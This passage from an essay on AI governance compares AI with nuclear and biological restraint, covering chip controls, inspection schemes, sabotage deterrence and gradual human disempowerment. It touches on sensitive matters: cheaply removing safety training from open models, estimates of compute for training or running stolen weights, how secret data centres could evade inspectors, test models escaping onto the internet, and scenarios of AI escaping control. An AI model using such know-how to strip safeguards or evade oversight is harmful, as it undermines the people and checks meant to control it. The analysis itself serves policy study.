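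Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research (*Implementation Update*). In June it ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" or where oversight was poor, and suspended the rest. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, and an NIH official had flagged another 172. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, and the order's definition included making a germ resistant to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would leave the country more vulnerable to disease.

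The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It permanently bars federal money for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it escape a vaccine and recreating an extinct germ. Researchers whose work might produce such an outcome can get money only after an independent board has reviewed the work. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

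The policy restricts only federal funding, so laboratories that take no federal money can continue the research, and stopping them would require a new law. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described limits on private research as something for a working group to explore. The policy also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, so a researcher may still use AI to design a germ that no one could use federal money to make.

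Wain-Hobson welcomed the ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Other supporters of tighter rules worried that the ban's vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would fund (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Allen Segal, ASM's strategy chief, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

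The government was due to set up the board by mid-October and publish detailed guidance by mid-November. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the agency would keep flagged projects on hold until both existed. The projects were still on hold in early September, and by then some researchers had been waiting for more than a year.

### Edited embryos

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place developed in 2012, made it far easier to alter genes. Altering an embryo's genes, known as germline editing, usually alters those of its descendants too. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore, the organisers of Asilomar, asked scientists not to use germline editing to make babies for the time being. An international summit in Washington that December took much the same position. It accepted laboratory research but called it irresponsible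 to start a pregnancy before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and some had urged him not to do it, but none warned the public. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

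Scientists almost everywhere condemned him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Berg and other scientists proposed in 2019 that countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 96 countries with relevant policies and found that 75 prohibited such pregnancies and none expressly permitted them.

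He Jiankui's experiment shows that one determined person can defeat a request that nearly every other scientist respects. The request may still have been useful, since no rush of imitators followed. How much a single breach matters depends on what the technology can do afterwards. His experiment harmed, or at least endangered, three children and perhaps their descendants, while one breach of a ban on a highly contagious germ could endanger everyone.

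Commercial pressure has grown since then. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing. The same year, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos. Their members treat existing patients with changes that are not inherited, and they have a commercial reason to want restraint, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their business.

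### Mirror life

The proposed ban on mirror life is the closest case to Joy's relinquishment, because scientists are asking one another to give up something that does not yet exist. Many molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. In every known organism, DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would have left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins. Researchers have already made mirror DNA and proteins, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. These might make long-lasting drugs, because the body has trouble breaking them down.

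A living mirror cell is much harder to make. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues judged that it was at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. Of the 38 scientists who signed the 2024 paper in *Science*, some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was any great danger.

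They changed their minds after working through what would happen if mirror bacteria escaped. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and a detector that fits a molecule may not fit its mirror image. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares a foreign protein for recognition, and did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, but mirror bacteria might keep growing. They might also do well outdoors, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them and many predators might not digest them.

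Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror cells would cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people. They did not think containment would solve the problem. Scientists could breed a weakened strain, as biologists did after Asilomar, but once it existed someone could remove the weakness fairly easily. Nobody could spread antibiotics or resistant crops across whole ecosystems. The benefits looked small by comparison, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell.

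The evidence is good for individual molecules and much weaker for whole organisms. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it might grow slowly or starve. Adamala and colleagues answer that some common bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness. The obvious way to find out would be to make a mirror bacterium, and Kourilsky raised the same difficulty at Asilomar. In this case, though, Adamala and colleagues think no containment would make the test safe enough. They suggest studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules instead.

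They therefore recommended that nobody make mirror organisms, that funders refuse to fund attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few essential components, such as a complete mirror genome. They wanted research on drugs made from mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells to continue without new restrictions.

The idea soon gained support. An appeal at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 opposed creating mirror life. In June the Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris, the first of a planned series, and the head of the institute's ethics committee said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for such research, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people might misuse. The American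 policy of July 2026 went further, with a footnote that lists the creation of mirror organisms among the work that federal money may not support.

Scientists disagree more about the research that leads up to a mirror cell than about the cell itself. Before a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be bad. But Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) also reports that some scientists thought the benefits of related research deserved more weight. One difficult case is a mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles a cell's proteins. It could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but would also bring a mirror cell closer. A ban on only the last step is easy to accept now, but it leaves less time to react if someone decides to take that step.

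The ban has hardly been tested, since nobody can break it yet. Still, scientists who wanted to make mirror bacteria gave up the goal before they had laboratories, careers and investors depending on it, and that is an achievement.

### Looking for technologies that people gave up

Two projects have looked for restraint across many technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected military and civilian cases in which governments or scientists held back from technologies they might have pursued. He argued that people underestimate how common this is because abandoned technologies leave few traces. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but hesitated. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and human challenge trials,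 in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

Both projects help refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, since a few clear counterexamples are enough. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, because researchers who search for restraint will find cases of it and miss many attempts that failed. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to list dangerous technologies without regard to what happened next, then count how many were given up.

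It is also hard to know why people stopped. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961 after 15 years and about $1 billion. Missiles had made the aircraft much less useful, so the cancellation may not have been an act of restraint, even though a crash could have scattered radioactive material. AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by requiring a strong incentive to pursue the technology, but someone still has to judge how strong the incentive was, which is hard even for a case as well documented as Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons.

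### Where restraint held

The biological cases differ most in what their supporters asked people to stop and in who could punish them for carrying on.

| Case | Length | What was off limits | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu halt | January 2012 to January 2013 | Making H5N1 spread better among mammals | Agreement among colleagues | Signatories complied, then most resumed |
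| American funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Loss of grants | About half the projects won exemptions; case-by-case review followed |
| American suspension and ban | Since May 2025 | Federal money for a much wider range of risky work | Loss of grants, for up to five years | Dozens of projects stopped, many on tuberculosis |
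| Edited babies | Since 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Reputation at first, then criminal law in some countries | He's three known births |
| Mirror life | Since December 2024 | Making a mirror organism | Funders' refusal; American funding ban since July 2026 | Nobody can make one yet |

These pauses were easier to accept because nobody had to give up much money. No company was selling flu viruses that spread between ferrets, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead of editing them. Mirror bacteria would have few uses that chemistry could not also serve. AI developers would find a halt much harder to accept, because the general-purpose models that cause the most concern are also their main product.

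The number of people able to do the work also affected whether a pause held. The bird flu experiments needed expensive, secure laboratories, and the 39 researchers who signed the pause made up much of the field. A mirror cell would take large investments and major technical advances. CRISPR is cheap, and many fertility clinics could learn to use it, which probably helps explain why the ban on edited babies was the one somebody broke. Training frontier AI is still limited to relatively few groups, as bird flu research was, but many more people could run a copied model, as with CRISPR.

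Finally, restraint was easier to defend when the target was narrow. The 2014 pause was limited to three kinds of virus, and the people asking for a ban on mirror life can specify which organism nobody should make and leave related research alone. The 2025 order used a much broader definition and soon stopped work on tuberculosis, a disease that kills more than a million people a year. That gave microbiologists who might have accepted a ban on a few experiments a reason to oppose the whole policy.

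## 2023–2026: treating chips and AI models like uranium and bombs

From 2023 on, many people who wanted limits on AI proposed controlling what developers need to build a dangerous model, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of plutonium. They did so because nobody could describe a dangerous model in advance as exactly as biologists could describe mirror life when they asked for a ban on it.

### From an inspection agency to a treaty on chips

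The best-known early proposal was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said they expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect every project above some level of ability or compute, and could restrict how widely a developer released its models. Tracking chips and electricity would help to find such projects. Companies could start complying voluntarily, and nobody would need a licence for weaker models.

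Altman and his co-authors thought stopping altogether would be too hard. The cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of builders was rising, so a halt would take something like worldwide surveillance. But falling costs also make it harder for an agency to find every large project it has to inspect.

The secretary-general of the United Nations backed an AI counterpart to the IAEA the same year, but nobody had worked out how it would operate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a design. Each government would first regulate its own developers. Companies would have to give notice before any training run above a set amount of compute. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission. An International AI Agency would then align the national rules, check that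 countries complied with them and help members share the benefits.

A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would get countries to join. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had certified. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its certificate could not rely on a stockpile for long. He also cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips are advanced AI chips, so the rule would leave most of the industry alone.

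Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a similar bargain in July 2024, which he called "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's speech. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their hold on the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

Belfield expects the agency to start among American allies, without China, because of spying fears and Chinese anger at the export controls. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up. But China is the other main AI power, and controls on atomic energy would have been pointless in 1946 if they had left out the Soviet Union. Belfield answers that the export controls already cut China off, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way back in.

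American policy has since moved away from Belfield's plan. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and let buyers in the middle group purchase more chips if they met security standards. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule. In December Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell one of its stronger chips to approved customers in China if the American government got a quarter of the revenue. Belfield had counted on support from both parties to keep the export controls in place. Some controls remain, but selling exceptions to them does not reward careful regulation.

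### Chips compared with uranium

The best argument for treating chips like bomb material is that so few companies can make them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The comparison is less favourable on other properties.

| Property | Uranium and plutonium for bombs | Advanced AI chips |
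|---|---|---|
| Amount one project needs | Kilograms, with a floor set by physics | Thousands or more, falling as methods improve |
| What an inspector can measure | Weight, composition, radiation | Number of chips, use of electricity |
| What shows harmful intent | Enrichment far above what most reactors need | Nothing visible from outside |
| Useful life | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms | A few years at the frontier |
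| Use of a poorer grade | Ordinary reactor fuel will not explode | A larger number of older chips can do the job at greater cost |
| Where it ends up | Inside the bomb | In the data centre, ready for the next model |
| Making another | Takes the same amount again | Copying a model takes almost nothing |

The row about where the input ends up matters a great deal because controlling plutonium means controlling the bombs that contain it, whereas a finished model contains no chips. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. Centrifuges also stay where they are and can make fuel for either reactors or bombs. Belfield likewise compares a training run to enrichment and argues that inspectors could monitor either while it happens.

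Chips are better compared to centrifuges than to uranium, but the comparison is discouraging because nuclear controls have been least effective at limiting enrichment. A. Q. Khan's network smuggled centrifuge technology for years, and Iran came close to a weapon with centrifuges that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it to own.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the non-proliferation system is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They do not think chips meet that condition. Export controls give rivals a strong reason to find a substitute, so in their view the controls can delay rivals but cannot permanently deny them the technology. Belfield agrees that the controls encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, but when he wrote he judged the smuggling small and Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away. The two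 sides mainly disagree about how long the lead in chips will last and whether that is long enough to justify organising a treaty around it.

### How a limit on chips loosens

Better methods can weaken a limit on chips even if nobody smuggles any. Suppose regulators worry about models that take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly the largest runs of 2025 by outside estimates. A good chip of the early 2020s can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but delays in moving data leave perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

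5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000.

Suppose that each year developers find ways to get the same result with a third of the operations needed the year before. After three years they would need one twenty-seventh as many operations, which would take about 5,400 chips. Someone willing to train for 300 days would need about 1,800.

The estimate depends heavily on the rate of progress. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, but the true figure could have been between five and fourteen months. Over three years, the number of chips needed would fall from 145,000 to about 1,000 if compute needs halved every five months, or to about 24,000 if they halved every fourteen. Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones, so a small group might not get the full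 reduction.

Bomb designers have improved their methods too, but physics limits their gains much more. A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Designers can lower it by compressing the material or surrounding it with a neutron reflector. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium in 1945, and the American government has since disclosed that 4 kg could be enough. By those figures, better designs reduce the plutonium needed by a third. AI developers whose efficiency triples each year need a third fewer chips for the same result in under five months.

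Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread a training run across distant sites. He argues that frontier runs will keep growing, perhaps to 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, and that few companies could pay for them. This is a good answer if the danger always lies in the newest models, but it doesn't help with an ability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as skill in designing pathogens. After frontier models reach that level, other developers will reach it later at lower cost.

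Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then be inspecting more and more ordinary businesses. Eventually they might also have to restrict research on better algorithms, which is very close to the relinquishment that Joy proposed.

### Copied weights and open models

Once a model has been trained, running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To hold the model in memory and run it quickly, a thief would need at least 13 common AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice perhaps 16. That is about one nine-thousandth of the number in the example above.

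Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can get them without stealing them. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero pointed out that anyone could download models about one generation behind the best, and that a little extra training could easily and cheaply remove a model's safety training. They accept that governments can influence who builds the leading models, but think it next to impossible to prevent a model's misuse or stop its spread once it has been built.

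Open release also creates a problem for a chip treaty. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if free models are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, governments have less reason to stockpile controlled chips or to fear being denied them. Chips would still limit how many copies of a model someone could run. A criminal with 16 chips cannot run a million agents at once, so controlling large clusters would still be of some use even after a model was stolen.

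### Checking chips without seeing the work

In a 2023 study comparing AI with nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker thought that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements had been, if governments prepared. They would need affordable, secure ways to check what chips had been used for without exposing business secrets. They would also need to build a partial inspection system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly when they wanted to.

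The simplest check is on a chip's location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a coded message arrives within ten milliseconds, the message and reply together have travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the sender. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country its chips were in, though customers would choose whether to install it.

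Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing. They could check a random sample for any that had worked on an undeclared run. If a developer secretly used a share *f* of its chips and inspectors checked *n* of them, the chance of missing every misused chip would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching 5,400 misused chips among 145,000, inspectors would need to check only about 80. The fall in the number of chips needed for a run is therefore no great problem in a data centre that inspectors know about, but it makes a secret data centre much harder to find. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 145,000 chips draw some 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, while 5,400 draw under eight, as many ordinary buildings do. Iraq evaded nuclear inspectors in the same way, by keeping its secret work off the list of declared sites.

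In 2025 Baker and four colleagues described six fairly independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement covering thousands of advanced chips. One relied on security features inside the chips and two on separate devices attached to them. The other three relied on people, for example by protecting employees who report a violation. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six. But Baker and his colleagues said that many of the devices either did not exist yet or had never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

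Even if a monitoring device works, the country being monitored may not accept it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American calls to add location tracking. Nvidia denied there were any back doors. In 1946 Stalin's government similarly worried that inspections would reveal targets to the Americans.

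Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, begins his warnings for AI with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would allow three at most. That summer the two sides gave up on a complete ban and agreed to stop tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing continued for decades. AI negotiators could make a similar compromise by starting with the giant data centres that satellites can see, but this would leave out the small clusters that better algorithms make more useful each year.

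### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected rivals to act against any country building a superintelligence that might dominate them or escape control. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side would know that the other could wreck its project, so neither would try for dominance.

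A government would use spies and hackers to watch for a rival's bid for AI dominance. It would worry most about a project that used AI systems to do the research needed to build better ones, since that could produce a sudden lead. If it found such a bid, it could secretly sabotage the training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. To keep the conflict under control, the strategy recommended that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and eventually allow some mutual inspection.

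The first problem is detecting the bid. A missile silo has one purpose, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one that serves customers, and an important new algorithm might be visible only to the people who wrote it. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that AI companies have leaked a great deal and rivals probably know a lot. But their strategy also asked companies to guard their weights better against criminals and terrorists, which would make it harder for a rival to see that nothing alarming was going on.

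It is also unclear when a government should act. North Korea's first nuclear test happened on a known date, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and no event marks the point where it has gone too far. A government that attacks early hits an ordinary business, but if it waits, the rival may have already copied the model elsewhere. Governments deter one another over vague lines in other disputes, though they usually have time to correct a misunderstanding. The strategy assumes that AI might leave them very little time.

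The sabotage must also do lasting damage. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor did not end Iraq's nuclear programme either. An AI company can keep copies of its work in several places, so an attack might delay it by only months.

The most serious difficulty is the comparison with mutual assured destruction, in which each side promises to retaliate after an attack and neither has to act if deterrence works. MAIM requires a government to strike first, at a rival that has attacked nobody and may have nuclear weapons. No country was willing to risk a war over North Korea's bomb, and the United States and China are far stronger than North Korea. If a rival doubts that anyone would bomb its data centres, the threat will not restrain it.

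TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* supports MAIM and recommends combining it with non-proliferation and more chip production in the United States, because relying on Taiwan is a "glaring vulnerability". Making more chips in the United States would reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan, but it would not address the doubts about sabotage.

The fear of a lasting lead is still reasonable. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says people look to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, among other cases, for lessons about superintelligence. Some American generals wanted to use that monopoly to launch a preventive attack. MAIM is most believable where both sides already inspect each other and have agreed what would count as a bid for dominance. That arrangement would amount to an arms control treaty, and sabotage would be only the penalty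 for breaking it.

### What a "Manhattan Project" would mean

American officials also invoke the wartime Manhattan Project, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Rebecca Gibbons collected examples in War on the Rocks in September 2026. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the existing competition "Manhattan Project 2". That November a White House order made the same comparison for a plan to train AI on government scientific data.

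Only the commission's version would clearly start a race for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposed such a project because a huge government compound would reveal to China exactly what was happening and might provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts. The Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

Gibbons recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter, drafted by Szilard, that warned Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. The fear was reasonable in 1939, but in November 1944 American investigators captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone. A government that starts an AI programme out of fear of China could find it just as hard to stop if the fear proves exaggerated, particularly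 after it has spent the money.

The phrase also implies a finish line. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes how others treat it. AI is useful in proportion to how good it is, so a country slightly behind has a slightly worse tool. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, similarly expects human-level AI to follow the path of other innovations that do not work by physical force. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, that a superintelligence might give its first owner a lead nobody could overcome, but they call the idea unproven. The case for a Manhattan Project, and for MAIM, depends almost entirely on that exception.

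### Rules for behaviour, and resilience

Klyman and Piliero, who criticise the nuclear comparison, would instead regulate how governments use AI. They cite the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to manoeuvre dangerously near each other. It has outlasted several generations of ships because it never mentioned their technology. A similar agreement could require countries to warn one another of AI accidents or the start of large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes a government answerable for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise developers.

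Another precedent they cite is less encouraging. In 2015 the Chinese and American presidents pledged not to steal each other's business secrets by hacking, but within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Someone also has to check whether a promise about behaviour is kept, and border inspections can't reveal what a country intends.

Klyman and Piliero do keep one idea from nuclear history, that of sharing safety technology with a rival. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the principle of permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from working without authorisation. Each side was safer if the other had them. An AI equivalent would be worth giving to a rival, but nobody has invented one that keeps working after someone copies and retrains the model.

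Horowitz and Kahn would rely on existing standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications, and on national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The last example is stricter than the rest of their argument suggests, because a company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Applying the same rule to frontier models would mean requiring a licence to sell them.

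In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should aim for resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm, rather than try to keep AI in few hands. They wrote that non-proliferation requires more intrusive enforcement as models become cheaper to build, and that it makes society brittle because everyone relies on a few companies and has few other defences if a single model leaks. They would put protection close to where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email service can block suspicious messages whoever wrote them.

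This is good advice for harms made up of many small incidents, such as email fraud. An engineered plague is different because defenders may not get a second try, the same objection that weakened Kurzweil's example of computer viruses. In practice, each approach depends on the other. If a limit on chips delays a dangerous ability by three years, the delay helps only if someone uses it to work on vaccines and safer software.

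The most recent detailed critique is the essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026 and Minval later ran in Russian. It questions how much the nuclear treaty achieved, and also objects that companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it and that the technology is entering nearly every industry.

According to the essay, which Digi24 also summarises in *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, AI has not had an event like Hiroshima. The test models that escaped onto the internet in 2026 worried officials, but the harm was limited and far from most people's lives, so the incidents were unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight. The voluntary commitments that AI executives made at the White House that same month fit this prediction. The essay concludes that AI needs a system of its own. That is probably right, but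 it leaves most of the problem unsolved, since any such system will still need something that inspectors can check.

### Who should decide, and who should own the models

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison most useful as a warning about power in one person's hands. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that others might use to harm millions. The president at least faces elections and impeachment, while the executive answers to investors. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) make the related point that releasing a model can affect everyone's security before governments have written any rules.

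The AI problem is easier in one way. Presidents have sole authority to order a nuclear launch partly because a warning of attack might leave only minutes to respond. A company spends weeks or months preparing a release, so requiring an outsider's agreement would be far less harmful than it might be for a president under attack.

Gibbons also compares AI with nuclear weapons in terms of what the Pentagon calls surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and "under positive control". Unlike armies, which guard warheads so that nobody else can use them, AI companies earn money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. She wants stricter test environments and, if necessary, delayed releases, but doubts that surety for AI could ever be as good as it is for nuclear weapons.

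Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, thinks AI should be publicly owned. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he calls it absurd to regulate cleaning products more strictly than a technology whose makers compare it to bomb material. He suggests, half seriously, that the European Union buy Anthropic. He mentions estimates that a share sale by the company could raise a trillion dollars or more, which is over four times the Union's annual budget. The American government would almost certainly object to the purchase.

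The United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed the Baruch Plan itself, which doesn't fit his claim that the plan failed because it asked that country to give up its advantage on a promise. His claim that the world settled on government ownership is true of bombs but not of American power reactors. Government ownership also did little to restrain the governments that built tens of thousands of warheads.

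A government might want fewer limits on AI than a company does. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to drop its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which courts found unlawful. If the government had owned the company, it could have pursued the same aims without a contract.

Belfield offers a less drastic version, in which the United States and its allies would join with companies to train frontier models at a few well-guarded sites. Several governments would have to agree on what to build, which might restrain any one of them. The plan would also concentrate the most powerful models at those sites and exclude China.

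LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than governing it internationally. Nuclear history gives some support for starting at home, since the American law on licensing private reactors came three years before the IAEA began work. Specialists brought together by the Federation of American Scientists in 2026 saw no international mechanism in operation for governing AI. An international inspector would need national records of chips and training runs to check, just as the IAEA starts from each country's accounts of its nuclear material.

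## Being made obsolete: how far nuclear and biological experience covers it

Nuclear weapons and pathogens do harm through attacks or accidents. AI could also do harm by working as intended. If AI takes over more of what employers, customers and governments need people for, people could lose their income, then their influence and finally control of their future. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, calls unchecked AI a "creeping economic, social and political menace" and wants global rules stronger than the nuclear treaty.

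Becoming obsolete is different from dying out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. Its definition requires that people have lost that influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. A city that lets AI run its water supply does not meet the second condition if the council can still replace the system.

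### Wiener, Good and Moravec

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. As evidence, he cited a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how it valued each position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

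Wiener thought the main danger was speed, because people may not understand what a machine has done until after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This could happen even if the machines were no cleverer than the owner.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have directed their Roman masters. This is much closer to obsolescence than to a revolt, because the master keeps his title while somebody else makes the decisions.

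I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, applied the idea to research. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes this forecast, which turned out wrong.

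The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quoted in 2000, treated replacement as the next step in evolution. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that human culture still needed human bodies, but machines did more of the work of maintaining it every year. He argued that once machines could repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could continue without people, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec (1998) recalled that the book had predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or about 2028.

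### Losing influence without a takeover

None of these writers explained in much detail why governments and companies run by people would let this happen. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues offered an explanation they called gradual disempowerment. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that people could lose their influence over society in a way that is "effectively irreversible".

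The argument starts from the fact that institutions need people. People have influence through their votes and their choices as customers, but also because companies need workers and armies need soldiers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and choices as customers become easier to ignore. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI system plotting against anyone.

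In the economy, a company first replaces workers with AI to save money. It then lets AI decide what to buy and where to invest, because waiting for a person takes too long. Competitors have to do the same or lose business. As wages become a smaller part of total income, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

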